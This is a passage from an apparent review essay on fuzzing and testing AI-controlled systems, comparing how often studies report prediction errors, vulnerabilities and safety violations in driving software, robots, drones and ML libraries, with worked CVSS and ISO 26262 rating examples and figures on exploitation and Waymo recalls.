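Pang and colleagues used the failing cases to repair the aircraft networks. They labelled the dangerous moments by hand with actions that would have avoided the collision, then trained the networks further on these examples and on randomly sampled runs. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, down from 139. The average reward from 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed, from 30.73 to 30.74. When He and colleagues reran CureFuzz on repaired models, they reported a similar drop in failures of 73%.

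Each study used one fuzzer both to generate the training cases and to test the repair, so the repair may have worked mainly against that fuzzer. Kang and colleagues tested this on BipedalWalker by repairing the policy with crashes from one method and searching for new crashes with another. After a repair with CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more crashes than before and MDPFuzz found 26% more. Only the repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes helped against all six methods, although SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes.

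Repair can also create new failures. The original walking policy failed from 16 of 1,000 random starts. After being repaired using crashes that MDPFuzz found, the policy failed from 13, but the original had handled about nine of those.

The crashes can serve as training data for a warning system. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise runs that were about to fail, and its accuracy was above 95% in most tests, even on crashes from other fuzzers. But its input was the last 25 steps before each crash, when the robot may already have been falling, so the test doesn't show whether a warning would come early enough to prevent the fall.

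### Could any controller have avoided the crash?

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines a *bad state* as one from which every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state. For example, two aircraft that start a few metres apart and head straight for each other will collide whatever the policy does, so the crash gives no information about the policy under test.

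Pang and colleagues argue that all their starting states were solvable. Their argument is fairly strong for CARLA, where the tested car starts at rest and, they say, the other vehicles won't cause a collision, so the policy could avoid one by staying put. For the aircraft, they limit speeds to 1,100 feet per second and say that a safe series of actions always exists, but they don't explain in the paper how they checked this.

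Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the task from the same start. The second policy's success shows that the task was possible, which makes the simulator or the starting state less likely to be at fault. The check is conservative because it discards a start when both policies fail, even if a better policy would have succeeded. It can also count a crash that was unavoidable, since the second policy might have succeeded because it faced easier traffic. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that CARLA picks other vehicles' turns at junctions at random and that testers cannot fully control this.

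Tappler and colleagues tested policies that play the video game Super Mario Bros. A search program first plays the level by trial and error, going back to try something else whenever Mario dies. It produces a route to the goal and a list of *boundary states* on that route, where one wrong action can lead to a bad state. The testers then put the policy into each boundary state and let it play for 40 steps. If Mario dies, the policy could have avoided it, because the search had already found a way from that state to the goal.

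The safest policy, which could only run and jump to the right, still failed about 10% of these tests. The least safe, which had the most actions to choose from, failed about 38%. The study found these safety failures through search, and used fuzzing to produce varied, successful runs against which the team compared the policy's reward.

The method works only on tasks that a search can solve, and *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the search can take a lot of computation and may find no boundary states. The same paper lists two fuzzing frameworks that look for avoidable failures. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), one of them uses rules of thumb from classical AI planning as the oracle, so it doesn't need to compute a better policy for comparison.

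These studies mostly check only that the values of a starting state are within permitted ranges, not whether the state would occur in real use. An encounter between aircraft can be physically possible but very rare. If a test starts in the middle of an encounter, the policy might never have reached that state itself, because its earlier advice would have kept the aircraft further apart. The share of failing tests doesn't measure how likely the starting states are either. In CARLA, the same policy had a valid crash in 7% of random tests and 15% of MDPFuzz's tests, because MDPFuzz deliberately searches for failures.

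### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and outputs a robot's movements. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in a simulator with seven objects, including a can, a carrot and a sponge. Each test placed one object on a table in a particular position and orientation.

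FATE-VLA begins with scenes that differ as much as possible from earlier ones. Once it has seen both successes and failures, it trains a simple statistical model to predict failure and, in one of its two versions, scores each candidate scene:

score = α × *p*<sub>fail</sub> + (1 − α) × *d*

*p*<sub>fail</sub> is the predicted chance of failure, and *d* is the distance from the nearest earlier scene, scaled from 0 to 1. The weight α rises from near 0 to 0.85 during the run. In an invented example, one scene has a predicted failure chance of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, while a second has 0.3 and 0.9. Halfway through the run, when α is 0.5, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.60, so FATE-VLA tests the second, more novel scene. When α reaches 0.85, the scores are 0.71 and 0.39, so it tests the first, which will probably fail.

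One model, GR00T-N1.6, had a success rate of 64.4% on a baseline set of scenes and 34.7% on harder scenes from FATE-VLA. A failure means that the robot did not grasp and lift the object. Kanwal and colleagues describe the search as steering towards "high-risk" scenes, but their oracle does not check whether the arm hit anything or could have hurt anyone. By the definitions used here, these are task failures rather than safety violations.

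### Faults in ordinary control code

A drone or robot can also behave dangerously when no learned policy is at fault. One fuzzer for mobile robots, PHYS-FUZZ, accounts for the robot's physical properties and hazards. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a fuzzer that recreates real drone tests in simulation and makes them harder.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents SaFUZZ, which tests how a drone behaves when it changes modes. The mission software, the flight controller and a human pilot can each take control, and each has its own timing and emergency procedures. SaFUZZ waits until the drone is in a chosen situation, such as take-off, and then sends a command after a varying delay. It also changes conditions such as wind, GPS quality and compass interference.

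The oracle is a decision tree that sorts the tests into passed, failed and invalid. Checking only whether the drone finished its mission would be misleading, because the drone could complete its planned route after a pilot switched to manual position control and failed to take over.

In one series of tests, the pilot requested position control during take-off. All 20 runs failed when the request came within a second, 65% failed when it came between one and five seconds, and none failed when it came later. The delay was only an indirect cause, since every failure in the middle group occurred while the flight controller was still in its stabilising mode, and none after the mission software had taken control. Developers can fix a fault like this by changing how the software handles the transition, without any retraining. Chambers and colleagues found several failures that the drone's developers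 had missed, and checked their simulation results in field tests with real drones.

Bug reports give a rough idea of how often each kind of problem occurs in AI-controlled robots. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 885 bugs from 80 projects. The study did not use fuzzing, so its figures reflect what users and developers noticed and reported.

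| Symptom | Number |
|---|---|
| Program crashes | 170 |
| Display and interface errors | 136 |
| Unreliable output from the AI agent | 104 |
| Abnormal movement, such as a jittering arm | 89 |
| Program hangs | 88 |
| Conflicts and collisions, real or simulated | 42 |
| Eight other symptoms specific to these robots or common to all software, and hardware faults | 211 |

The study's text reports 316 symptoms specific to these robots, but the rows in its table add up to 348. By either count, most of the symptoms could occur in any software.

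A robot arm may hit a table because the model chose a bad movement, or because ordinary code sent a good one to the wrong joint. Because the symptom doesn't identify the cause, Liao and colleagues classified causes separately, and they attribute most of the causes specific to these robots to the agent's reasoning and decisions. If a fuzzer reports only the collision, developers must find the cause themselves. Running a second policy through the same control code, as Kang and colleagues did for a different reason, would help. If both policies hit the table, the shared code is the more likely cause.

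### Medical devices

Published fuzzing studies of AI in medical devices are hard to find. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SaFUZZ and FATE-VLA tested cars, aircraft, drones, games and robots, but no medical devices.

In its guidance on medical device cybersecurity, the US Food and Drug Administration includes fuzz testing, along with tests of malformed and unexpected inputs, in the vulnerability testing that manufacturers should document when they apply to sell a device. Fuzzing an insulin pump's wireless interface would fit this description, but it would not show whether a learned dosing policy gives a safe series of doses. To test that, a fuzzer would need a realistic simulated patient, a rule for identifying dangerous blood sugar levels, and a way to tell whether a different series of doses could have kept the patient safe.

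## Why they are reported less often than prediction errors

Of the 125 fuzzing studies in the August 2026 survey, 49 report misclassification. Only eight report a security vulnerability and six a safety violation.

| Failure type | Studies | Share of the 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 49 | 39.2% |
| Crash or runtime error | 33 | 26.4% |
| Numerical inconsistency | 29 | 23.2% |
| Security vulnerability | 8 | 6.4% |
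| Safety violation | 6 | 4.8% |

The five counts add up to 125 only by coincidence, since some studies have several of these labels and others have none of them.

In these studies, misclassification is about six times as common as vulnerabilities and eight times as common as safety violations. This could mean that AI systems rarely have the more serious faults, or that researchers seldom look for them or cannot easily recognise them.

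### How the reviewers chose the studies

The reviewers searched five databases, including Google Scholar and the ACM Digital Library, for papers from January 2015 to February 2026. They found 3,905 records, or 1,996 without duplicates. Keyword filters reduced these to 187, and the reviewers kept 45 after reading titles and abstracts.

They then added 30 papers from the reference lists of those 45 papers and 137 papers that cited them. They dropped four of the resulting 212 for quality or relevance and read the other 208 in full. This left 127 papers, two of which were duplicate versions.

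Of the 212 candidates, 79% came from citations. Papers tend to cite work on similar targets, so if the original 45 papers were mostly about trained models, following their citations would have added more such papers. The survey does not list the targets of those 45 papers separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The reviewers included only studies that used a recognisable fuzzing loop on an AI system. They excluded papers that only optimised an attack on a model, only measured coverage, or used AI to fuzz ordinary software.

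### Researchers test models more often than complete systems

Trained models were the target in 59 of the studies, libraries in 38, compilers in 14 and complete systems in 13. One study tested both a model and a complete system. *EAST* (2026), a paper on injecting faults into simulated robots, describes a similar division in the wider literature, where many neural network testing methods examine single components.

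Testing an isolated model can reveal wrong predictions but not collisions. If all six safety studies tested complete systems, they make up 43% of the 14 studies that did. At most 49 of the 60 studies that tested models, or 82%, reported misclassification.

With these figures, the eightfold difference is the product of two factors. There are 4.3 times as many model-level studies as system-level ones, and a model-level study is 1.9 times as likely to report misclassification as a system-level study is to report a safety violation. Researchers' choice to test models rather than systems would then account for most of the difference.

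Both percentages are upper bounds, because the survey's text does not break down failure types by target. The safety figure is too high if any of the six studies tested only a model, and the misclassification figure is too high if any of the 49 tested complete systems. The remaining factor could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.9.

The same argument works less well for vulnerabilities. Libraries are the second most popular target, yet most studies of them report no vulnerability. Even if all eight vulnerability studies tested libraries, they would make up only 21% of the 38 library studies, and the survey also links the vulnerability label to some security tests of models.

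The field's early focus on models explains little of this. Only 13 of the 125 studies appeared before 2021.

### A changed label is easier to recognise

A fuzzer can detect a changed label automatically, but a person usually has to judge whether an attacker could exploit a flaw or whether the system could have avoided a collision.

Some vulnerabilities are therefore probably hidden among the 33 studies that report crashes, although the survey does not show how many.

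Vulnerabilities can also be overreported. An analysis of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 found that researchers had obtained CVE identifiers of questionable quality. Some vulnerabilities reported in AI systems may therefore be weak, although the analysis covered fuzzing in general.

Fuzzers for ordinary software rely heavily on crashes to detect faults. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 fuzz drivers from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. These small programs pass generated inputs to the code under test, and only 18.9% of them had an oracle that checked whether the code worked correctly. The rest could miss any fault that let the program continue.

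AI fuzzers use explicit rules more often than crashes to detect failures. In the August survey, 44 studies have a specification-based oracle and 26 have a crash oracle. But specification-based oracles include rules about valid inputs and about how outputs should change, as well as safety rules, so the 44 studies don't show that safety rules are easy to write.

### A simulated drive takes longer than a model query

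*MoDitector* (2025) presents a fuzzer that searches for collisions caused by one chosen part of a driving system. The fuzzer took an average of 176 seconds to process a scene, and the simulator used 98% of that time. At this rate, it could test about ten scenes in half an hour. In the same time, MalFuzz produced 2,624 files that fooled one of its malware classifiers, so it must have run the classifier at least that many times.

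Some simulations take much longer. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) reports that one road scene can take up to 20 to 30 minutes to simulate on a powerful desktop computer. But simpler simulations can be much faster. MDPFuzz ran about 150 times as many tests on a simple game as on a simulated car in the same amount of time.

The survey counts any study that reports at least one violation, and driving fuzzers usually find several within hours. Slow tests therefore reduce the number of violations a team finds, but seldom to zero. Time and expense more likely affect the survey's figures by discouraging teams from testing complete systems at all. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes such tests as expensive and time-consuming, and lists faster testing as an open problem.

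Setting up the tests also takes work. After the LGSVL simulator was discontinued in 2022, *MoDitector* had to adapt two earlier fuzzers to a different simulator and driving system before comparing them with its own.

Cost can't explain the shortage of vulnerability reports, because calls to library operators are cheap.

### Many perception errors never change what the car does

Even if every team tested complete systems, they would find fewer violations than prediction errors, because other parts of a system can correct or ignore a wrong prediction. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) argues that a driving network's average prediction error is a poor indicator of how well it drives. Several studies have measured how often prediction errors affect driving.

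#### Altered stop signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested printed stop signs that earlier researchers had designed to be invisible to object detectors. They filmed full-size signs from the roadside at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector missed them. They then reproduced these rates in a simulator by randomly deleting detections of the sign. The simulated car also had a planner, a controller and a tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next.

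The signs fooled the detectors between 5% and 71% of the time, depending on the attack and the detector. Yet the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

The attacks worked mostly at distances where a missed sign did not matter. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack cut the detection rate at 20 to 25 metres from 80% to 38%, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still recognised the sign in 90% of frames. The tracker was therefore tracking the sign in time for the car to stop.

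This protection has limits. When Wang and colleagues designed an attack that accounted for the car's braking distance and the rest of its software, the violation rate rose by around 70%, presumably percentage points because it had been zero. The study also used old detectors, so it is better evidence that masking happens than of how often it happens in current cars.

#### Random errors in one part of the system

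*MoDitector* took 100 scenes in which the driving system Pylot had driven normally and added random errors to the output of one part at a time. For perception, it changed the size or position of the boxes that mark detected objects. For prediction, which estimates where other vehicles will go, and for planning, it shifted points along the path.

| Part with added errors | Small errors | Moderate errors | Extreme errors |
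|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 3% of runs failed (errors up to 10%) | 6% (up to 20%) | 19% (up to 50%) |
| Prediction | 1% (up to 0.1 m) | 17% (up to 0.5 m) | 45% (up to 1 m) |
| Planning | 3% (up to 0.1 m) | 15% (up to 0.2 m) | 31% (up to 0.5 m) |

These are averages of three repetitions, which sometimes differed widely. With extreme perception errors, for example, the failure rate ranged from 9% to 29%.

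Even so, most runs succeeded at every level. But random errors may partly cancel out over time, while a real model can make the same mistake frame after frame. When the fuzzer searched for harmful perception errors, it found an average of 55 collisions in which only perception had failed shortly before the impact. In one, the car misjudged the positions of other vehicles while turning left, judged the gap safe and kept accelerating. The team reran these collisions with correct perception data, and 89% no longer occurred.

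Collisions often involve several errors. When the team ran AV-Fuzzer on Pylot, the team could not attribute 47 of the 98 collisions to a single part. With another fuzzer, BehAVExplor, it could not do so for 190 of 265. In most of these cases, several parts had made errors before the crash, a combination that testing one model alone cannot produce.

Many safety violations also don't begin with a wrong prediction, as with the planner bugs that DriveFuzz found. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that failures often concentrate in the planner and that configuration errors cause a substantial share of faults.

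#### Networks that steer directly

Masking an error requires something that can correct it. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* examined three networks that turn camera images directly into steering angles. The researchers generated 90 road scenes and tested each network on them, first by comparing its steering angles with the correct ones, then by letting it steer a simulated car.

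They considered an average error of 2.5 degrees or more too large, and a car unsafe if it strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Network | Scenes with a large average error in which the car strayed | Scenes with a small average error in which the car strayed |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 of 37 | 40 of 53 |
| Chauffeur | 15 of 15 | 57 of 75 |
| Komanda | 23 of 24 | 53 of 66 |

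Large errors almost always led to unsafe driving. In the two exceptions, the road was too short for the car to stray far enough. Small errors also accumulated. In one scene, the steering was never off by more than one degree, yet the car moved over 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

These results are the opposite of the stop-sign results. The networks date from 2016 and were trained on a single video of about 34,000 images, so their failure rates are weak evidence about modern end-to-end systems. But the results do show that a prediction error is not necessarily harmless just because another driving system would have corrected it.

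### Problems with counting studies

The survey counts studies, so ConFL counts once although it found 84 vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers. Eight studies could together report hundreds of flaws.

Counts of individual failures are not a reliable comparison either. Many of MalFuzz's misclassified files were variants of the same originals, and retraining might correct many of them together. Vulnerabilities can usually be counted by their specific causes in the code, but prediction errors have no comparable unit. Running the fuzzer for longer could make them seem almost arbitrarily common.

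The survey also leaves out research that tests the same systems by other means. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* had covered more than 90 papers on testing complete driving systems by 2022, compared with 13 system-level studies of all kinds in the fuzzing survey. Many of the 90 use search, sampling or adversarial attacks without a loop that the fuzzing reviewers would recognise as fuzzing. If all of them were included, safety violations might be reported as often as misclassification. But a fair comparison would also have to include the adversarial attacks on isolated models that the reviewers excluded, and those mostly report wrong predictions.

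The February 2026 cutoff has a smaller effect. It excludes GRIEF, which found flaws in language-model servers, and ToFu, which tested tools for agents. Even ten more vulnerability studies would bring the total to only 18 of 135 (13%), compared with 36% for misclassification.

### What crash-based fuzzing misses

In 2026, language models that read source code began finding large numbers of vulnerabilities in software that developers had already fuzzed for years. The comparisons below show which flaws fuzzers tend to overlook, but they cover browsers and open-source software in general, so their percentages do not apply directly to AI systems.

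#### Two tools on the same code

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google uses to find bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep uses a language model to review new code once a day and write tests that demonstrate any bugs it finds. The comparison covered April to September 2026.

| What is counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
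|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

The ranking changes twice, depending on what is counted. Many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates or needed no action, while BigSleep also found configuration problems with little effect on security. Counts of AI failures from different fuzzers are similarly hard to compare when the teams count duplicates differently.

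The bugs reported by the two tools overlapped by only 25%. The method behind this figure tends to underestimate the overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60%. By either figure, each approach finds many bugs that the other misses. Groß does not compare the cost per bug, because Google has not tuned either system for cost.

Mozilla's results suggest that fuzzers sometimes miss a flaw because they never generate the right input. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in Firefox. Mozilla had long fuzzed Firefox, but coverage was uneven because some parts are harder to fuzz than others. According to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), one of the bugs was 15 years old and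 another was 20.

For memory errors, Mozilla's system used much the same oracle as a fuzzer, so its advantage was in finding the input that triggered the bug. The model had to write a test that set off Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses, and it kept trying until it succeeded.

#### Flaws that never cause a crash

Fuzzers miss other flaws because their oracles cannot recognise them. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* describes NOVA, a system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks. NOVA analysed the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities.

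Only 557 of these, or 4%, were memory or calculation errors. Fuzzers are suited to finding these errors as well as resource and denial-of-service problems, which bring the total to 1,121, or 8%. Most of the other 92% leave the program running normally, for example by letting a user open another user's file.

The company has published no CVE identifiers and has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the findings. The findings are also unevenly distributed. Over half came from four of the six project groups, which together had fewer than 100 projects.

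The 8% figure is probably too low for libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, whose operators are mostly written in C and C++. NOVA's findings in those languages were concentrated in memory safety, which crash-based fuzzers test well. In Python, the main problem was broken access control. Much of the software around language models is written in Python, so a crash-based fuzzer could miss many of the most important flaws in that software.

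Fuzzers can find some of these flaws with a better oracle, as AgentFuzz and ToFu do for agents and their tools.

### Which sense of "rarer" holds

Published fuzzing studies report vulnerabilities and safety violations clearly less often than prediction errors. For safety violations, the main reason is probably that few teams fuzz complete systems, partly because of the cost. For vulnerabilities, the more likely reasons are that crash reports go unexamined and that many oracles detect only part of what an attacker could use.

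Safety violations are probably also rarer than prediction errors within a single drive if the car has a tracker, a map or other software that can compensate for a mistake. The three steering networks show that this is not true of every design.

Testing a classifier on its own cannot reveal collisions, and a crash oracle cannot detect a missing permission check. Low counts from such tests are therefore weak evidence that AI systems contain few vulnerabilities or few ways to behave unsafely.

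## Whether they matter more than prediction errors

Counting studies shows how often researchers report a type of failure, but not how much damage it does. In the August 2026 survey, a study of misread road signs counts the same as a study of flaws that expose private data. The claim that vulnerabilities and safety violations matter more therefore needs its own argument, and the best case for it has four premises:

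1. Each failure does more harm.
2. One flaw in shared software affects many systems.
3. An attacker can trigger the failure repeatedly.
4. The failure gets past the safeguards that absorb ordinary errors.

### How well the premises hold

**Harm per failure.** The worst vulnerabilities and safety violations do more harm than a prediction error, but it isn't clear that typical ones do. A collision is damage in itself, whereas a prediction error does none until a person or another program acts on it. However, only 16 of ConFL's 84 vulnerabilities had a high or critical score, and four of the ten traffic rules that SLaFE made Apollo break were about parking. A missed tumour on a scan can do more harm than a parking violation or a lower-scored vulnerability.

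**Shared software.** A flaw in PyTorch is present in every product that contains the affected code, although attackers can't reach it in all of them. Mistakes in trained models spread the same way, because many companies build products on the same few models. A fleet of cars also shares its software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway lanes with active construction on a single day in May 2026. No attacker was involved, and one possible cause was a failure to recognise the construction zone. Sharing therefore multiplies prediction errors too, but the repairs differ. A library patch usually removes a flaw from every updated copy, while retraining can create new failures, as it did for the simulated walking robot.

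**Repetition.** Autoware hit a parked vehicle only when the vehicle stood within a particular 66-centimetre range. A vehicle would seldom stand there by chance, but someone who knows the range could exploit it every day. How often a flaw appears in random tests is therefore weak evidence of how often it will cause trouble once an attacker knows about it. Of the four premises, this is the strongest for vulnerabilities. It is weaker for safety violations, because many involve no attacker. It also applies to some prediction errors, such as when a classifier labels altered malware as harmless.

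A safety violation has by definition got past the system's own safeguards, though another driver may still brake in time to prevent an injury. A memory error can defeat checks in the same program by changing the data they rely on. Other protections, such as a login or a firewall, may still stop the attacker. Sandboxes don't always prevent attacks, since five of the 34 flaws that AgentFuzz found were exploitable despite one.

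### How CVSS rates a vulnerability

Version 3.1 of CVSS calculates a base score from the damage an attack would do and how easy the attack is. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the formulas are:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The other four values describe the attack:

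- *V* is 0.85 if the attacker can use the network and 0.55 if the attack needs local access.
- *X* is 0.77 for a simple attack and 0.44 for a complex one.
- *P* is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 for an ordinary account.
- *U* is 0.85 if nobody else has to do anything and 0.62 if a victim has to, for example by opening a file.

The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

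The flaw in TensorFlow's `SparseBincount` has a score of 7.1. Its high losses of confidentiality and availability give an impact of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 1 × 0.44) = 5.18. For a simple local attack from an ordinary account, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.83. The sum is 7.01, which rounds up to 7.1. If a company let anyone on the internet call the same operator without an account, exploitability would rise to 3.89 with no change to the code, and the score would rise to 9.1, which is critical.

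A flaw that only lets such a visitor stop the service scores 7.5. A wrong label that exposes, changes and stops nothing scores 0, even if it makes a car drive through a stop sign. CVSS was built to measure only vulnerabilities, so it can't rank prediction errors against them. Version 4.0 has an optional field for danger to people, but it doesn't change the base score. A high score also doesn't mean that an attack is likely. BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* points out that a critical flaw that is hard to exploit may be less of a risk than a medium one that is easy to exploit.

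### How car makers rate a hazard

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, starts from the hazard instead of the flaw. Engineers rate each hazard in three ways:

| Rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E1: the driving situation is very rare | E4: the driving situation is common |
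| Controllability | C1: almost any driver could prevent the harm | C3: most drivers would struggle to prevent it |

Each scale also has a zero, for hazards that need no further rating. The standard uses a table to turn the three ratings into a safety level, and adding the numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, the strictest, while 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough. The level determines how rigorously the company must develop and test the parts involved.

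DriveFuzz found a bug in Behavior Agent that makes a car turn into a lane without detecting a vehicle already there. In a driverless taxi, an engineer might rate this bug S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. With an attentive driver who can brake, C3 might drop to C2 and the level to C. The bug that needs a slope of more than 30 degrees might get S3, E1 and C3, which total 7 and give level A. These ratings are illustrations, since real ones depend on the vehicle and the engineers' judgement.

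Exposure is how often the situation occurs, not how often the software fails in it. The rating also doesn't depend on whether the failure began with a wrong prediction, a planning bug or an attack. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough, such as a camera model that cannot read signs in fog. In car safety, a misread sign can therefore be as serious as any other failure that leads to the same hazard.

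### A frequent small error and a rare large failure

Neither rating system estimates total harm, which also depends on how often the failure happens. For a frequent error, the expected harm in a year is *n* × *m* × *h*, where *n* is the number of errors that year, *m* is the share that safeguards miss and *h* is the average harm from each missed error. For a vulnerability, it is *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance of a successful attack that year and *H* is the harm the attack would do.

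The figures in this example are invented. A fleet of robotaxis misreads a million signs a year. Maps and tracking software correct all but one in a thousand, and each of the remaining 1,000 errors costs $200 in delays and minor damage. The fleet's software also has a flaw that would cause $20 million of damage if exploited.

| Situation | Misread signs, per year | The flaw, per year | Which is worse |
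|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of an attack | $200,000 | $400,000 | The flaw |
| 0.5% chance of an attack | $200,000 | $100,000 | Misread signs |
| 2% chance of an attack, but safeguards miss one error in 100 | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | Misread signs |

With the original safeguards, the order reverses at an attack probability of 1%, because 1% of $20 million is $200,000. If the safeguards miss one error in 100, the order reverses at 10%. A fuzzer that counts misread signs helps estimate *n*. The result depends just as much on the other four numbers, and few of the studies measure any of them.

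The calculation also treats a loss of $20 million once in 50 years as equal to a loss of $400,000 every year. A company that could afford to lose $400,000 a year might not survive losing $20 million at once, and a regulator may care more about one crash with many deaths than the same number of deaths spread over many years. Anyone who gives extra weight to disasters will prefer to fix the flaw even somewhat below the 1% threshold.

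### When the wrong prediction is the harm

The example assumes that other software, such as a map or tracker, corrects most errors. Medical diagnosis, lending and policing may have nothing comparable. A patient whose cancer the model misses may go untreated, an applicant with a wrong credit score may not get a loan, and police may arrest the wrong person because of a false face match. If nothing corrected the million errors in the example, they would cost $200 million a year, ten times as much as an attack that was certain to happen.

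One reply is that a doctor or a loan officer reviews the output, but this helps only if the reviewer has enough time and information to disagree with it. Another is that a dangerous misdiagnosis is a safety violation if the hospital has a rule against it. That fits the definition, but it answers the objection only by reclassifying the worst prediction errors. The objection succeeds for these systems, where prediction errors can matter more than most vulnerabilities.

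Testers could rate each prediction error by the harm it would do in use. They could then report ten dangerous errors separately from a thousand trivial ones, which isn't possible with most counts of misclassifications.

### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of published vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck, examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. These were in all kinds of software, including Windows and Linux, so they are not a sample of flaws in AI systems. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck (2026) reports 1% for 2025.

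Those percentages probably underestimate how many flaws attackers will eventually use. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited (495, whatever their age) divided by the number of CVE entries published in the same six months. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer edition of the same report, 148 of the 495 (30%) had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack. Some of the 1,061 are therefore likely to be added to the list of exploited vulnerabilities later, and attacks that nobody notices are never counted.

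The ratio has also fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, mainly because people now publish many more vulnerabilities. The number of exploited vulnerabilities still rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

Even so, the low rate is a good reason not to treat every CVE entry as a disaster. In the invented example, lowering the chance of an attack from 2% to 0.5% changed the order. But an average across all software is a poor guide to any one flaw. Attackers are far more likely to use a flaw in a server that accepts requests from the whole internet than one in an operator that only its owner can call.

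### What fuzzers usually find

Most bugs that fuzzers find in ordinary software are also less dangerous than data theft. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) analysed 23,907 bugs that Google's fuzzing service found in 316 open-source projects between 2016 and 2020.

| Main effect | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, such as a timeout or crash | 12,316 | 52% |
| Unintended logic, such as an integer overflow | 5,613 | 23% |
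| Confidentiality, such as reading outside a buffer | 3,232 | 14% |
| Integrity, by writing outside a buffer | 438 | 2% |

Only 98 of all the bugs had a CVE entry that referred to the bug report, but more may have been vulnerabilities. People had registered 40 of the 438 out-of-bounds writes, about 9%, but only two of the 4,054 timeouts, so they evidently considered the writes more important. Ding and Le Goues suggest that developers may leave bugs unregistered because they don't know what a CVE entry is for or want to avoid the process of requesting one.

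The study is several years old and covers conventional software, so its percentages may not hold for AI systems. For example, seven of the 13 new bugs GPU-Fuzz found involved invalid memory accesses. A loss of availability can also be serious, as when perception software crashes in a moving car.

A collision in a simulator and a wrong label in a test are both evidence of what could happen in use, though neither injures anyone. The collision is usually more direct evidence, because the whole driving system failed to prevent it. It is weaker evidence if a simulator error caused it or if the scene would almost never occur on a real road.

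### Recalls of driving software

Recalls and lists of exploited software can show that safety problems and vulnerabilities occur outside the laboratory, but they can't show that these do more harm than wrong predictions.

Waymo recalled its driving software several times in 2025 and 2026. In the United States, a recall can be a software update that the company installs itself, supervised by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the December 2025 recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a school bus but then drove on. This broke a traffic rule that protects children. The cars had reacted to the bus at first, so the mistake was probably in deciding when to continue, although they may also have lost track of the bus's stop signal.

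Waymo had updated the software on 17 November, before the recall, but Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

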